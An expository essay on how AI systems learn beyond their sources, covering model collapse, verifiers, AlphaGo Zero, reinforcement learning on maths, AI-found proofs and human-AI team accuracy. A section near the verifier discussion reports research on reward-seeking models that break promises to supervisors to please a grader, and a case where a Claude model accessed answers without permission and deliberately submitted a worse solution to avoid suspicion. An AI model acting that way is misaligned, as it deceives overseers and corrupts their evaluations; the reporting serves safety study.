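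Common answers eventually disappear too. Each model copies the chance variations in its predecessor's output and adds its own, until only one answer is left. Shumailov and colleagues proved that, in this simple case, an answer's chance of being the one left equals its share of the original data. So if 60% of the original sources gave the same wrong answer and the rest gave the right one, 60% of such chains of models would end up giving only the wrong answer, and 40% only the right one.

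Real models add other errors, because they never learn the proportions perfectly. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole training set, trained the next model on that, and so on. The ninth model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Performance suffered much less when each new model also received a random 10% of the original text.

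The experiment's results are less alarming than its title suggests. In the position paper *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that in an earlier version of the experiment, the models' error rose at first, then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They also object that many such studies delete all the old data after every round, which developers have no reason to do.

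Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when developers keep the old data. They trained small language models on children's stories and had each model write new stories for the next round of training. Errors rose from round to round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the old stories were kept too.

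The researchers explain the difference with a simple linear model. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error, so the error after ten rounds is ten times the error after one. If the data accumulate, round *i* adds only about 1/*i*² as much error as the first, because each round's output is a smaller share of the total. After ten rounds the error is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100, or about 1.55, times the error after one, and it stays below 1.65 times however many rounds follow.

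Even when the old data was kept, models that generated pictures of faces slowly got worse, and details such as glasses disappeared from their output. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained only on real data. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that replacing as little as 0.1% of the data with synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its data set grows.

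These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because researchers define model collapse differently. A review by Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether errors grow without limit, while the proof about 0.1% concerns whether errors keep shrinking as the data grow, so both findings could hold for the same model. Schaeffer, who worked on both the review and Gerstgrasser's experiment, thinks the catastrophic predictions are exaggerated but the loss of rare cases is a real danger.

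Later work focuses more on where data come from than on whether they are synthetic. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. A model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing, as long as that output traces back only to stable sources.

Kang and colleagues' experiments fit this view. They had a language model rewrite ordinary web pages in a clearer style, then mixed one part rewritten text with two parts ordinary web text. With large amounts of data, models trained on this mixture reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web pages alone. Training only on the rewritten pages did not give this speedup, and training only on newly generated "textbooks" gave clearly worse results. A rewritten page probably keeps much of its human author's knowledge, whereas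 a textbook written from a few keywords depends more on what the model has learned. These experiments covered only one round of synthetic data, so slower damage could still occur over many rounds.

A developer needs some original data to check whether synthetic data have lost rare cases, because nobody can identify the missing cases from more output by the same models.

### Checking synthetic data before using them

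Synthetic data can even improve on the model that produced them if something separates the good examples from the bad. Feng and colleagues trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues, which are certain properties of tables of numbers. Its first answer was accurate to within 1% for 20% of the problems. When it produced 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was that accurate for 60% of the problems. But the candidate that the model rated most likely was that accurate for only 19%, so the model's own ratings were not a good way to find the accurate answers.

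The researchers then trained new models on the first model's answers. Even 10 million unchecked examples, 50 times as many as the original training set, produced a model worse than the first. When a perfect verifier kept only answers within 1% of the truth, accuracy nearly doubled.

A verifier doesn't have to be perfect. In Feng and colleagues' theory of yes-or-no labels, training succeeds if the share of wrong labels before checking is below

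*p*\* = 1 / (1 + *ψ*/*φ*)

where *ψ* is the chance that the verifier keeps a wrong label and *φ* is the chance that it keeps a right one. With no checking, both are 1 and the limit is one half. If 60% of the labels are wrong, a verifier that keeps every right label only has to discard slightly more than a third of the wrong ones. The right answers are then in the majority. This works only if the verifier can tell the difference. One that shares the sources' mistake would keep the wrong labels and throw out the right ones.

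A model that is good at a task is not necessarily a good verifier. When Feng and colleagues used Llama 3, a stronger model, to select news summaries written by Llama 2, the results were about as good as with random selection. Selecting with human-written reference summaries worked so well that training on the best eighth of the synthetic summaries beat training on the full human-written set, although the human summaries still contributed information through the selection. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites other studies with similar results.

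*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a linear model put through many rounds of checking moves towards the verifier's estimate, whether or not that estimate is correct. Suppose the true value is 100, the verifier's estimate is 105, and the model starts at 80. If each round halves the model's distance from the verifier's estimate, the model goes to 92.5, then 98.75, then about 101.9, and eventually approaches 105. It is most accurate after two rounds and then gets worse, but a developer who doesn't know the true value can't tell when to stop.

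Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on the best tenth of its own output. It reached 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. Without selection, its pictures deteriorated badly. But the verifier that chose the pictures had learned from the 60,000 real digits, so the generator received information from far more than 500 examples. Verifiers trained on fewer real digits brought smaller gains, and the weakest sometimes made the generator worse.

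*SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the usual remedies for model collapse require developers to control the training loop, know which model produced the data, or have correct labels. Someone who collects unlabelled text from the web may meet none of these requirements. They can use another model to check the text, but if that model learned from the same web pages, it may have learned the same mistakes.

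## Learning from results instead of from people

A verifier trained on people's writing may share their mistakes, but the rules of a game don't depend on what players believe. If most Go players overrate an opening, a model that imitates them will overrate it too. The player with more territory still wins, so a system that learns from results can discover that the opening is worse than players think if it tries the alternatives often enough.

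Samuel's checkers program learned partly from results, though he had to set the value of the pieces by hand. Later programs needed less help from people.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. *Learning to Play* (2026) says the game is so subtle that no scientist found rules of thumb that worked well, so programs had to learn from databases of games or by playing against themselves. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, first learned from human games to predict experts' moves, then improved through self-play. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games.

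AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network with two outputs. For any position, it gives each possible move a probability *p* and estimates the result *v*, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before each move in its training games, the program also ran a search of 1,600 simulations, each of which followed a line of play a little further and used the network to judge where it led. The search favours moves that the network rates highly, moves that have turned out well so far, and moves it has rarely tried. The program learned as follows:

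1. The network started with random weights, so the first games were close to random play.
2. The program played both sides of a game and searched before every move. It recorded how often the search had tried each move, as a set of probabilities *π*.
3. At the end of the game, the rules determined the winner. Each position received a result *z*, which was +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
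4. Training adjusted the network's weights to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*, plus a small penalty for large weights.
5. If the new network won at least 55% of 400 test games, it replaced the old one, much as Samuel's Beta took over Alpha's formula. Then the program played more games.

The first part of the formula makes the network better at predicting who will win. The second part is the measure used in imitation, but here the network imitates the program's own play after a search. For instance, the network might give one move a probability of 60% and another 10%. If the search shows that the first move loses a group of stones six moves later, it may use 1,300 of its 1,600 simulations on the second move. Training then pushes the network's probability for the second move towards 81%, so the next search starts from better guesses.

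After 36 hours of playing against itself, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100 games to none.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on games between human experts. This network started out stronger than the self-taught one but was losing to it within 24 hours, even though it remained better at predicting professionals' moves. The self-taught network was better at predicting who would win the professionals' games.

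Through self-play, AlphaGo Zero learned Go differently from people. Beginners learn early about "ladders", in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. It also found standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, but later it more often played some that people had not played.

In December 2017 DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with a program called AlphaZero. The rules of Go work the same way when the board is rotated or mirrored, and DeepMind had built this fact into AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero didn't use it, but *Learning to Play* reports that AlphaZero was slightly stronger than AlphaGo Zero.

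The chess results come close to the test Ashby wanted, in which a machine wins by judging positions better instead of looking at more of them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, which judged positions by rules its programmers had written, searched 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 games out of 100 and drew the rest. Critics objected that Stockfish had played without its opening library and with a fixed minute for each move. In a later match of 1,000 games under fairer conditions, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

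People still supplied the rules, the network design, the search procedure and thousands of specialised chips. In Samuel's terms, they had put in a procedure. It contained no human opinions about how to play well, so mistaken opinions could not limit the result.

Learning from results has its own blind spots, because a program learns only about the positions that its games reach. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero. He slowly encircled one of its groups. A good human player would have noticed this plan, but it had rarely come up in KataGo's games against itself. Another program had found the weakness by playing KataGo repeatedly.

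### Language models and checkable answers

Developers apply the same principle to language models in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In a common version, the model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one, scoring the solution 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If two of eight solutions are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right solution is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the words of the right solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely.

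Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model trained this way, with no human examples of reasoning at this stage of training. Its score on the AIME, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model learned to write longer solutions and to go back and check its steps.

AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, but DeepSeek's model had already learned from an enormous amount of text. Without that, the method would hardly have worked, because a random network would almost never produce a right answer. If all eight solutions are wrong, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from them. Even a model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has only an 8% chance of getting it right at least once in eight tries. Self-play avoids this difficulty because every game that isn't a draw has a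 winner, however badly both sides play.

### Whether training on results adds ability

This dependence on earlier training led to a dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. If the model could already solve a problem some of the time, reinforcement learning may only make it more reliable.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, investigated this with a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is

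1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of a right answer per attempt has about a 63% chance of at least one in 100 attempts, since 0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37. Pass@*k* measures reliability when *k* is 1, but when *k* is large it shows whether the model can produce a right answer at all.

They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better when *k* was small, but the original "base" models overtook them when *k* was large. An invented test of 100 problems shows how both can happen:

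| Problems | Base model's chance per attempt | Trained model's chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 40 easy ones | 50% | 95% |
| 20 hard ones of a familiar kind | 5% | 30% |
| 20 hard ones of an unusual kind | 5% | 0% |
| 20 that neither model can solve | 0% | 0% |
| **pass@1 for the whole test** | **22%** | **44%** |
| **pass@100 for the whole test** | **80%** | **60%** |

Here training has doubled the score for a single attempt but removed the approach that occasionally worked on the unusual problems. This can happen because training makes the methods that earn rewards more likely, which leaves less probability for other methods.

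Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities came from the base model and could not go beyond it. On this evidence, learning from results made models more accurate but did not widen what they could do. Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model, did give models new patterns of reasoning, because the student can copy methods it would not have found itself.

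One objection is that with a large *k*, lucky guesses can count as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. In a June 2025 reply, Wen and colleagues counted a solution only if another language model judged the reasoning correct as well as the answer. By that measure, the trained models did better than their base models on AIME problems at every *k* tested.

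Others argued that the training in such studies had been too short or too narrow. In May 2025, researchers at Nvidia reported that after much longer training on more varied tasks, their model solved some problems that its base model had failed in every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond what its base model can do, if the training follows a curriculum, which usually moves from easier problems to harder ones. This could help because a model that never solves a hard problem can still earn rewards on an easier one, and what it learns there may give it some chance of solving the hard one.

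The two sides may also disagree more about wording than about substance. A language model gives almost every string of text at least a tiny probability, so with enough attempts even a very poor model would write any given proof, just as Ashby's doodling child would eventually write any equation. AlphaGo Zero's random starting network could likewise have played a perfect game by chance, but nobody would say it already had the skill. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts the base model gets.

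For long tasks, better reliability can have the same effect as a new ability. If a proof has 300 steps and every step has to be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the proof about once in 50 trillion attempts. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it about once in 20. Even if both models can use the same methods, only the second will produce the proof in practice.

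Yue and colleagues' result is still informative because they used numbers of attempts that a computer can make in practice. It is good evidence about early-2025 training methods on problems of moderate length. It does not establish a general limit on learning from results, and the later replies make such a limit unlikely.

### Proofs that nobody had written

By autumn 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, so the proofs can't have been in the training data. The systems had usually learned from both text and results, and they had checkers to test their work as they went. The proofs are therefore evidence about the combination, and they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

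#### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

In 1954, the physicists Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a new type of theory (4 gravitons, *Yang-Mills Exists*, 2026). Physicists now use theories of this type to describe forces between particles, including the strong force that holds atomic nuclei together. Calculations with these theories agree very well with experiments, but nobody had proved that the quantum version makes mathematical sense in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the "pure" theory, which leaves out matter, does make sense. One of its language models had produced the proof, including a version in Lean.

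OpenAI asked outside experts to organise the examination of this and other results. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and the experts "shepherds". The Nobel laureate David Gross chaired the Yang–Mills committee of five physicists and mathematicians. Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote on 3 November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), that they were checking whether the definitions in the Lean proof matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

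They did find a mismatch. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. People who knew the subject still had to decide whether the theorem was the right one to prove, even though a computer could check the proof.

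The committee also found that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited". So people supplied methods the proof depends on, as well as the problem and the checker. Human mathematicians build on earlier work too, and that doesn't make a result less new. But without proper credit, readers can't easily tell which steps the model found and which it took from others. Training on results may do little to correct this, because Lean accepts a valid proof whether or not it names its sources.

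#### The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture for the prime 5

DeepMind's result of December 2026 is about factorisation. Every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If √−5 counts as a number, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. Mathematicians measure the failure with an object called the class group, which has one element if factorisation is unique. The 5-torsion subgroup of the class group contains the elements whose fifth power is the identity, the group's equivalent of 1. Its size is always a power of 5 (1, 5, 25 and so on).

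In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that the average size of this subgroup, over all the number systems made by adding the square root of a negative number, is exactly 2 (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*). If the only sizes were 1 and 5, a quarter of the systems would have a subgroup of size 5.

The Chinese technology publication 新智元, in *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), reports that DeepMind's main paper proves this prediction and that people had made little progress on it before. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn proved the corresponding result for the prime 3 in 1971. For 5, the best earlier result was an upper limit that Kannan Soundararajan found in 2000. It allowed the average to grow roughly as the fourth root of the size of the numbers involved, so for numbers up to a trillion, the average could have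 been around 1,000 instead of the predicted 2.

According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), Cogentic, a system of many AI agents, produced the two papers. It ran on an unreleased version of Gemini 4, alongside a second system, Aletheia2. 新智元 reports that Cogentic also translated the main theorems into Lean from beginning to end without adding any assumptions.

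The only human collaborator was Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Concordia University and a visiting researcher at DeepMind, who guided the work. Other people had supplied the earlier number theory and the conjecture, including the exact number to aim for. A precise conjecture helps considerably, because the system doesn't have to work out what is true before looking for a proof. But specialists with the same conjecture and literature had not proved it in 42 years.

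#### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of these results came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It implies a tight limit on how much the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

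People contributed a good deal to this proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search, which began with an easier version of the mathematics, then moved to one that offered a chance of combining two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who commented that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Torres also cites Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, who contrasts Alpöge's months of work with Claude with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

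The Riemann proof shows that the expert and the model together outperformed every mathematician who had tried before, but it does not show that a model could have found the proof without an expert. The single-prompt results are better evidence of what a model can do when people supply little beyond the question.

The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written. Nobody could have read it in a day, yet mathematicians and programmers confirmed the proof by the following afternoon. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

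- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed on their own computers.
- The theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid according to several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages.

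On 4 December the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance", but predicted that reaching human understanding would be arduous.

### The verifier as the remaining limit

A system that learns or searches using results can surpass its makers and sources, but only in what its verifier measures. The Yang–Mills proof nearly went wrong because of this limit, since Lean would have accepted the weaker theorem.

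A checker can also contain bugs. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs that year, and that people soon found several in Lean's core and in other proof checkers. Some users worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner has never seen an agent do this unless someone told it to. He nevertheless built con-leche, a checker with a mathematical proof of its own correctness, and the Lean community used it to check the Riemann proof.

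Few verifiers are that strict, and their errors matter more on harder problems. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If a model is right half the time, 99% of the accepted answers are right. If it is right only once in 1,000 attempts, the verifier accepts about ten wrong answers for every right one, so only 9% of the accepted answers are right. Reinforcement learning would then mostly reward mistakes, most often the kinds that fool the verifier.

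A model may even learn to aim for whatever the verifier rewards. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for safety, call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like one that does what they intend, so the researchers had to distinguish the two.

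Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

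A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, but only 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during the run. Across 14 programming tests, later versions also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences on harmless choices of coding style, such as the type of quotation marks, although the trend was stronger in some tests than others.

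The researchers trained the beliefs into the model because a model that reads about a grader in its instructions may suspect it is being tested. They also tried the method on an open model, gpt-oss-120b, where false beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour in the grader's favour by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points after the model had been trained to cheat on tests.

These findings show that training on results can teach a model something other than the task. They don't show how often a released model would behave like this, because these versions of o3 were not finished products. Højmark and colleagues argue that adding more kinds of task may not fix the problem, because a model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards will score well on all of them. They cite a case from Anthropic's testing in which a Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers without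 permission, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

In Go this hardly matters, because satisfying the verifier and winning are the same thing. But code can pass every test and still fail in use. Højmark and colleagues expect a reward-seeking model to pursue what looks correct over what is correct when the grader is flawed. If there is no grader, nothing makes such a model behave as its developers wanted.

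Many important tasks have no quick and reliable verifier. AlphaGo Zero learned from nearly five million results in three days, but a five-year medical trial produces its main result once. A history of a war or a plan for a city may never produce a result that everyone accepts as a score. Skills a model learns from mathematics and programming may carry over to such work, but developers can't tell whether they have without some way to judge the work. Developers usually use people's approval instead, so the model can again learn mistakes that people fail to notice.

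## How far the user's judgement limits what a tool achieves

A tool can score higher than its user on a test and still help that user very little. Testers usually give the tool a complete, well-written question and mark its answer. In everyday use, users have to work out what to ask and decide whether to act on the reply. According to the argument from users, how well they do these two things limits what the tool can achieve for them. Researchers can measure how much this matters by testing people alone, the tool alone, and the two together.

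### When a user improves on the tool

Suppose a tool answers 90% of questions correctly and its user 60%, and their mistakes are independent. The user sees each of the tool's answers and either accepts it or falls back on their own. Let *a* be the chance that the user accepts a right answer, and *b* the chance that the user rejects a wrong one. The user can end up with the right answer in three ways:

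- The tool is right and the user accepts its answer: 0.9 × *a*
- The tool is right and the user distrusts it, but gets there unaided: 0.9 × (1 − *a*) × 0.6
- The tool is wrong, the user rejects its answer, and the user's own is right: 0.1 × *b* × 0.6

Added together, these give

joint accuracy = 0.90 − 0.36(1 − *a*) + 0.06*b*

Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time, and its user is right 60% of the time when answering without it. If the user accepts 70% of the tool's right answers, rejects half of its wrong ones, and replaces each rejected answer with their own, they will be right about 82% of the time. That is better than the user would do alone, but worse than the 90% they would get by accepting every answer.

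Rejecting right answers lowers the total a lot here because they outnumber wrong ones nine to one and the user's own answer is often wrong. The user does better than the tool alone only if *b* is more than six times 1 − *a*. Someone who catches half of the tool's mistakes has to reject fewer than one in 12 of its right answers, and someone who catches them all has to reject fewer than one in six. Even perfect judgement brings the total only to 96%, because neither the tool nor the user has the right answer to the other 4% of questions.

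If the tool is right with probability *p* and the user with probability *q*, the six becomes

*p*(1 − *q*) / [(1 − *p*)*q*]

This ratio is 1 when the tool and the user are equally accurate, so any ability to tell good answers from bad ones helps. If the tool improves from 90% to 99% while the user stays at 60%, the ratio rises from 6 to 66. As tools get better, users have to become much better judges to keep adding anything.

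Being able to reject wrong answers also helps less if the user tends to make the same mistakes as the tool. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model in which a person and a tool each have several pieces of evidence, some of them shared. A person who overlooks the overlap counts the shared evidence twice. Suppose someone who is right 76% of the time alone gets advice from a tool that is right 69% of the time and has no evidence she lacks. By the paper's formula, her accuracy drops to about 75% if she treats the advice as fresh evidence. Some distrust of the tool would protect her from this.

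### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

In late 2024, Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in medical situations written by three doctors. In one, a student at the cinema suddenly develops a severe headache. The participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

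Given the full text, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. People without a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as those using one, and named a relevant condition more often.

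The transcripts help explain the gap. When people described the case themselves, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 the user began by giving only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Users then chose among the models' suggestions only slightly better than chance. The models offered 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were right, and the users listed 1.3, of which 39% were right.

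About 26 percentage points of the loss therefore came before anyone had mentioned a relevant condition in the conversation, and at least 34 came afterwards. Users were not responsible for all of the loss. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The models' own score also depended partly on people, because doctors had already chosen which symptoms to include in the text. A patient at home has to make that choice without help. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, so a developer who tested only with them would have missed much of the problem.

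### Doctors with and without a model

Doctors can get less from a tool than it achieves alone, even though they know which symptoms matter and can judge a diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to GPT-4 made no clear difference to doctors' scores, but GPT-4 scored much higher when the researchers ran it alone with a carefully refined prompt. Fifty US doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the suggested next steps.

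Goh and colleagues thought better prompts might have helped the doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial did not test this or the other explanations, such as doctors sticking with their first impression. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues took up the problem by customising GPT-4 to collaborate with doctors on a diagnosis.

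A newer trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), tested 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists, on difficult kidney cases. Doctors in the AI group gave up to three diagnoses, saw a suggestion that GPT-5 had produced in advance, and could then revise their answer. They did not have to write prompts, so the trial mainly tested whether they recognised good advice.

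| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, general cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Customised GPT-4, two ways of working together | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| GPT-5, kidney cases | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The trials scored answers differently, so the figures are comparable only within a row. In all three, the model alone did best.

The kidney trial comes close to measuring *a*. Doctors corrected 85 (48%) of the 178 responses in which they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Bad advice seldom misled them, as only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion. GPT-5's real benefit was probably nearer the 20-point gap between the two groups than the 32 points by which the AI group improved after seeing the suggestions. That group had started at only 25%, perhaps because its members knew that help was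 coming.

Other doctors have been easier to mislead. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. The drop was smaller, but still present, among more experienced radiologists.

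Training may help people use a model better. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a poorer country in which doctors took a course on AI. Those with a language model then scored 71%, against 43% for those without. A model may also help doctors more with deciding what to do than with making a diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 doctors, those with GPT-4 scored higher on open-ended questions about managing a patient's care.

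These results don't show that a hospital could leave diagnosis to the model, because someone had already examined the patients, ordered the tests and summarised the findings. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies in which language models outperformed people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was realistic and the clinicians were experienced.

### Results across hundreds of experiments

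The same pattern appears outside medicine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, in most of which a person made the final decision. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. So the users' own skill at the task did not limit what they could achieve with AI, but the average combination still wasted some of what the better of the two could do.

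The outcome depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, which used the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
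| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The joint-accuracy formula gives another reason. To beat the AI on hotel reviews, people had to reject its wrong answers at least 2.2 times as often as its right ones. With birds, people were more accurate than the AI, so they had to beat their own accuracy, which they could do by accepting its right answers only 1.6 times as often as its wrong ones. People with equally good judgement could therefore have beaten the stronger partner with birds but not with hotel reviews.

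Those experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces content such as text and pictures. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked small samples of the agents' work. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 better than people alone. In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 worse than the better of the two. The combination still fell short with better models, at least in published experiments, which often lag well behind the newest systems.

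Some users improve on tools that are much better than they are. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions in teams with AI systems. The people alone got slightly more than a third right. Someone who always knew which AI on the team had the best answer would have scored about 75%, but the teams reached 81.7%. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models outperformed experts on several tests, but the best model alone usually scored higher still.

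Two analyses of one experiment disagree about whether users helped the tool. People answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and morals, first alone and then in conversation with GPT-4o or a weaker model. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reports that people averaged 55.5% alone and GPT-4o 71%, and that people working with GPT-4o did better than either. Kong and colleagues fitted their model to the same data and concluded that GPT-4o would have done better without the people, who gave its information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. A small gap between the scores of a team and its tool is therefore weak evidence about whether the user helped.

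Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at working with an AI is partly separate from skill at the task. People who were better at inferring what information the AI had benefited more from using it, though they were no better at solving problems alone. Practice may develop this skill. In its March report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that more experienced users were more likely to get successful responses. But people who get poor results may give up early, which would also raise the success rate among experienced users.

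### Business advice in Kenya

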